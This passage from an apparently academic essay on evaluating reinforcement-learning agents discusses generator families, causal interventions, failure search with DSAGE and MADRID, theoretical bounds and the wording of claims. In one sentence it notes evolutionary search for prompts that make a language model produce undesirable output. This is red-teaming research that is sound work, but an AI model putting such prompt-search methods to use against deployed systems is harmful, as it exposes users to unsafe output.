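Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab), so P/V = rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. The model also predicts endless oscillations, but these disappear when we limit the number of prey the environment can support. The pesticide result still holds with that change, and also with a limit on how much each predator can eat.

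Modellers then look for the structure that produces the result in every version, and state that if this structure is present, the result follows, other things being equal. In Weisberg's account, modellers identify this conditional claim from the agreement between models, but the agreement does not confirm it. Confidence in the claim comes from earlier evidence that equations of the kind the models use can describe real populations. Anyone who applies the claim must still show that the structure is present and that nothing interferes.

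A passed test seems best read as supporting a conditional about real buildings, such as "in buildings with these features, the agent reaches its goal". Evidence that a building has those features must come from elsewhere. An agent's success in a generated maze is an observation of a real agent, so Orzack and Sober's objection applies only to the step from generated levels to real ones. Weisberg goes further and argues that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. That is doubtful for generators from one team, which may share structure because they share code. As Houkes and colleagues put it, "there is no strength in numbers here per se". *Derivational Robustness and Independence* sets a very demanding standard for high confidence, requiring that the result not depend on any of the false assumptions in the set.

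Which generator is added next matters more than how many there are. Houkes and colleagues describe the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's view that a variation is useful when it eliminates a rival explanation. The four navigation generators used by Jestel and colleagues all leave free space around the start and the goal. A fifth generator without that space would show whether agents rely on it, but another maze algorithm that kept the space would not.

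A larger change is to rebuild the task in a second simulator, which can expose errors in the physics that a new map would not. The second simulator must not be chosen or adjusted to fit the first, though, because their agreement would then be calibration rather than independent evidence. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman reproduced the pesticide result in simulations of individual animals, but Houkes and Vaesen have argued that Weisberg and Reisman discarded a version that failed to show it.

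### Fitting a public family

Fresh levels stop designers from tailoring a method to particular levels, but designers can still tailor it to a public family. Whiteson and colleagues described this as uncertainty overfitting. It can happen even if nobody tunes on the test. If many groups publish results on one family and build on whatever scored best, the methods that remain in use will suit that family.

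If the public family of generators is the target, fitting methods to it is progress. If it only stands in for the target, the benchmark's maintainers can replace some of the generators from time to time, or keep some secret for a competition. They can also test for overfitting by retraining an old and a new method on the public family and on a family recently written by another team. If the new method leads by 12 points on the public family but by only 3 on the other, it has probably been fitted to the public one. The maintainers should first check that the other team's family isn't so easy or so hard that all methods score alike.

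### The same score for different reasons

Two agents can pass the same test in different ways. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, showed this with agents they trained in small grid worlds. In one experiment, two agents had to collect a reward in a square room. One had trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and the other with the reward only in the southern quarter. When the reward was in the south, both nearly always found it. The team then moved the reward around the room and built a causal model of each agent from 1,000 episodes, which in this simple case amounts to a success rate for each quarter. The agent trained only with southern rewards succeeded 99% of the time in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

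Two other experiments used T-shaped mazes with a reward at one end of the crossbar. In the first, the floor (grass or sand) always corresponded to the side where the reward lay, until the team moved the reward without changing the floor. In the second, a tile at the start showed which way to turn, and the team pushed the agents to the opposite wall before they reached the turn. The table gives success rates in percent, with ranges covering rewards on the left and on the right.

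| Change | First agent, before → after | Second agent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward moved from south to north | 99 → 99 | 97 → 23 |
| Reward moved, floor unchanged | 99.6 → 99.6 | 99–99.6 → 47–54 |
| Agent pushed to the opposite wall | 99.6 → 99.6 | 98–99 → 0.4–11 |

In the floor experiment, the second agent had learned to follow the floor. In the last experiment, the agent had no internal memory and used the wall it was walking along as a reminder. Generating more levels would not reveal that habit, because the generator does not set the agent's position halfway through an episode. Experimenters therefore need to make changes during episodes as well as between them.

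These interventions can distinguish only between explanations that somebody has already thought of. Déletang and colleagues concede that once moving the reward has revealed a problem, it can be much harder to find the feature the agent relies on instead. Tests for goal misgeneralisation have the same limit, because the experimenter has to guess the substitute goal. Déletang and colleagues also built their agents to differ, so their experiments show that the procedure works but don't measure how often agents pass for the wrong reason.

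Sometimes the reason for an agent's behaviour makes no difference to whether it succeeds. In a grid world, one agent picked up a key only when a door was closed, and another always picked it up. Both reached the reward behind the door. Someone who cares only about success can ignore the difference, but it matters if picking up keys has a drawback.

### Searching for failures

An agent can have a high average score and still fail nearly always on a small group of levels. Random sampling finds these levels only as often as the generator produces them. A search instead uses the results so far to decide which levels to try next.

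Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, built an early system of this kind, DSAGE. It looks for solvable mazes in which a trained agent behaves in as many different ways as possible. The agent they tested had trained with ACCEL, the level-editing method, and they gave it 50 episodes in each maze. The search works as follows:

1. Run the agent in random mazes and file each maze in a grid by its number of walls and the agent's average path length. The longest possible path, 648 steps, means that the agent never arrived.
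2. Train a neural network to predict from a maze's layout where the agent will go and how long it will take.
3. Alter stored mazes many times and use the network's predictions, which take little compute, to fill a provisional grid.
4. Run the agent in a selection of mazes from all parts of that grid, file the true results, retrain the network and return to step 3.

Step 4 is essential because the network's predictions of path length were off by an average of 97 steps. DSAGE filled as many cells with about 34,000 mazes as the same kind of search without predictions did with 100,000, and random generation did worse than both. In one maze that DSAGE found, there were very few walls, but the agent got stuck in the upper half and ran out of time. The agent reached the goal in a cluttered maze with several dead ends. A test that measured difficulty by the number of walls would have missed the first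 maze.

Later searches look for situations with high regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which searches for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent trained to play simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas by ball position and stores situations for each combination of area and reference player. It repeatedly alters a stored situation, estimates TiZero's regret, which is how far it falls short of the reference player, and keeps the altered version if the regret is larger. One of the published failures involves the offside rule. Because regret is measured against another player, situations in which nobody could score don't count as failures. The thesis also uses evolutionary search to collect varied prompts that make a language model produce undesirable output.

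The share of failures in a search says nothing about how common they are. If f(ℓ) is the chance that the agent fails on level ℓ, its failure rate under generator g is

Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | g) f(ℓ).

A search instead yields Σ_ℓ q(ℓ) f(ℓ), where q is the mix of levels the search tried. This mix depends on the grid, the starting levels and the stopping time, and a good search makes failures as frequent in it as possible. Some levels in q may have zero probability under g. For example, DSAGE's nearly empty maze could never come from a generator of loop-free mazes, though it might be common in a family of open rooms. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the rule that n successes limit the failure rate to about 3/n assumes random levels.

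An experimenter can estimate how often a discovered failure occurs by writing a rule that lets a program recognise that type of level. The program then generates a large random sample of levels and counts the matches, which takes little compute because no agent has to run. If 120 of a million levels match and the agent fails on 60% of fresh levels of that type, these failures occur in about 7 of every 100,000 episodes, a rate that may be negligible in a game but not in driving.

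### What the simulator leaves out

The family may also lack something that matters in use, such as a slippery floor, a delayed sensor or people who step in front of the robot. Testing on more levels or generators from the family won't reveal a missing factor, whereas scores can still fall towards the edge of a range that is slightly too narrow. In Whiteson and colleagues' helicopter example, the designer may have only limited information about the wind. Déletang and colleagues note that a realistic simulator may not exist for an agent that acts in the real world.

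Real trials are the only direct check, and they are usually few, as in the navigation study, but even a few can test the simulator's predictions. Suppose the experimenter picks eight real layouts, four in which the simulated robot succeeds and four in which it fails, and the real robot fails in the same four as the simulated one. If the predictions were unrelated to the real results, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 70. This result would support using the simulator to compare layouts of that kind, but if all eight were empty, it would not support claims about crowds. According to Weisberg, Levins gave observation a similar role when he answered his critics, saying that modellers use it both to choose plausible assumptions and to test the predictions.

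### What theory can guarantee

Mathematical bounds can limit how far performance falls when the distribution of tasks changes, but only in terms of quantities that are hard to know. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that learn from n random training tasks and then adapt to tasks from another distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the expected drop in return is at most

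[√(2D) + √(2I/n) + √(2A)] / (1 − γ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between training and target tasks. It is the average of log(P/Q) over training tasks, where P is a task's probability in training and Q is its probability in the target. I measures how much information the learned parameters contain about the particular training tasks. A measures how much information each adapted policy contains about its own task, and is zero if the finished agent doesn't adapt. More training tasks can shrink the second term but not the first.

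The guarantee is weak. Suppose an agent trains only on loop-free mazes and half of the target mazes have loops. Each training maze is then half as likely in the target, so D = log 2 ≈ 0.69. With γ = 0.99, the first term alone allows a drop of 118, even though no return can exceed 100. For returns between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the drop to √(D/2), or 0.59. But half of the target mazes are like those in training, so the expected return on this scale can't fall by more than 0.5, which is a tighter limit than either bound gives.

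D can also be infinite, for instance if training includes tasks that never occur in the target. Liu gives a separate bound for agents that train on a broad range of tasks and work on a narrow part of it. By that bound, adding training tasks barely related to the target may not help. This is a reason not to add generators just for variety, although a weaker guarantee doesn't mean the agent gets worse.

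To use the main bound, you need to know the target distribution, the range of returns, and I and A, which are hard to measure for a large network. Anyone who knows the target distribution well enough to calculate D could usually draw test levels from it, and testing on those would be more informative than the bound. The theory is more useful for deciding what to vary, because Liu splits D into differences in starting states, the rules of the world and rewards.

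A simpler guarantee needs only one number, W. If no type of level is more than W times as common in the target as in the test family, and levels within each type are alike in both, then the failure rate in the target is at most W times the rate in the test. This is because failures on each type of level become at most W times as common. For example, if 10% of test mazes and 50% of target mazes have loops, W is 5, and a failure rate of 2% in the test can become at most 10% in the target. There is no such limit if the target contains a type of level that the test family lacks.

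### Wording the conclusion

"Method A generalises better than method B" claims more than any test can support. Weisberg's conditional is a better model: given these conditions, this result follows. He notes that further analysis can sometimes replace the vague "other things being equal" with a list of the conditions that defeat the result. For a comparison of methods, using the invented results for mazes with and without loops, a report could say:

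We drew six generators of mazes without loops and six of mazes with loops from the family in Appendix A, and retrained both methods under each generator. In mazes without loops, method A solved 6.0 percentage points more held-out levels than method B (95% interval 4.5 to 7.5). In mazes with loops, it solved 1.0 point fewer (95% interval 3.5 fewer to 1.5 more). That interval excludes an advantage of 2 points, the smallest we consider useful. One team wrote all the generators, and we never varied the reward, the agent's field of view, the step limit or the simulator.

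The last two sentences are the easiest to leave out of a report. For a language-model agent, the list of constants should also include the starting model, the scaffold and the model that wrote the environments.

A claim about a finished agent needs different details. The numbers here are invented too:

We finalised this agent before the test, and it solved 91% of levels from eight generators that we had not used for training or tuning. Its lowest score on any generator was 74%, in corridors narrower than 0.7 metres. A separate search found open rooms, about 1 in 2,000 random levels, where it circles the goal without stopping. We tested a single training run in one simulator, without moving obstacles or sensor delays, so we have no evidence about how the agent performs in buildings where either occurs.
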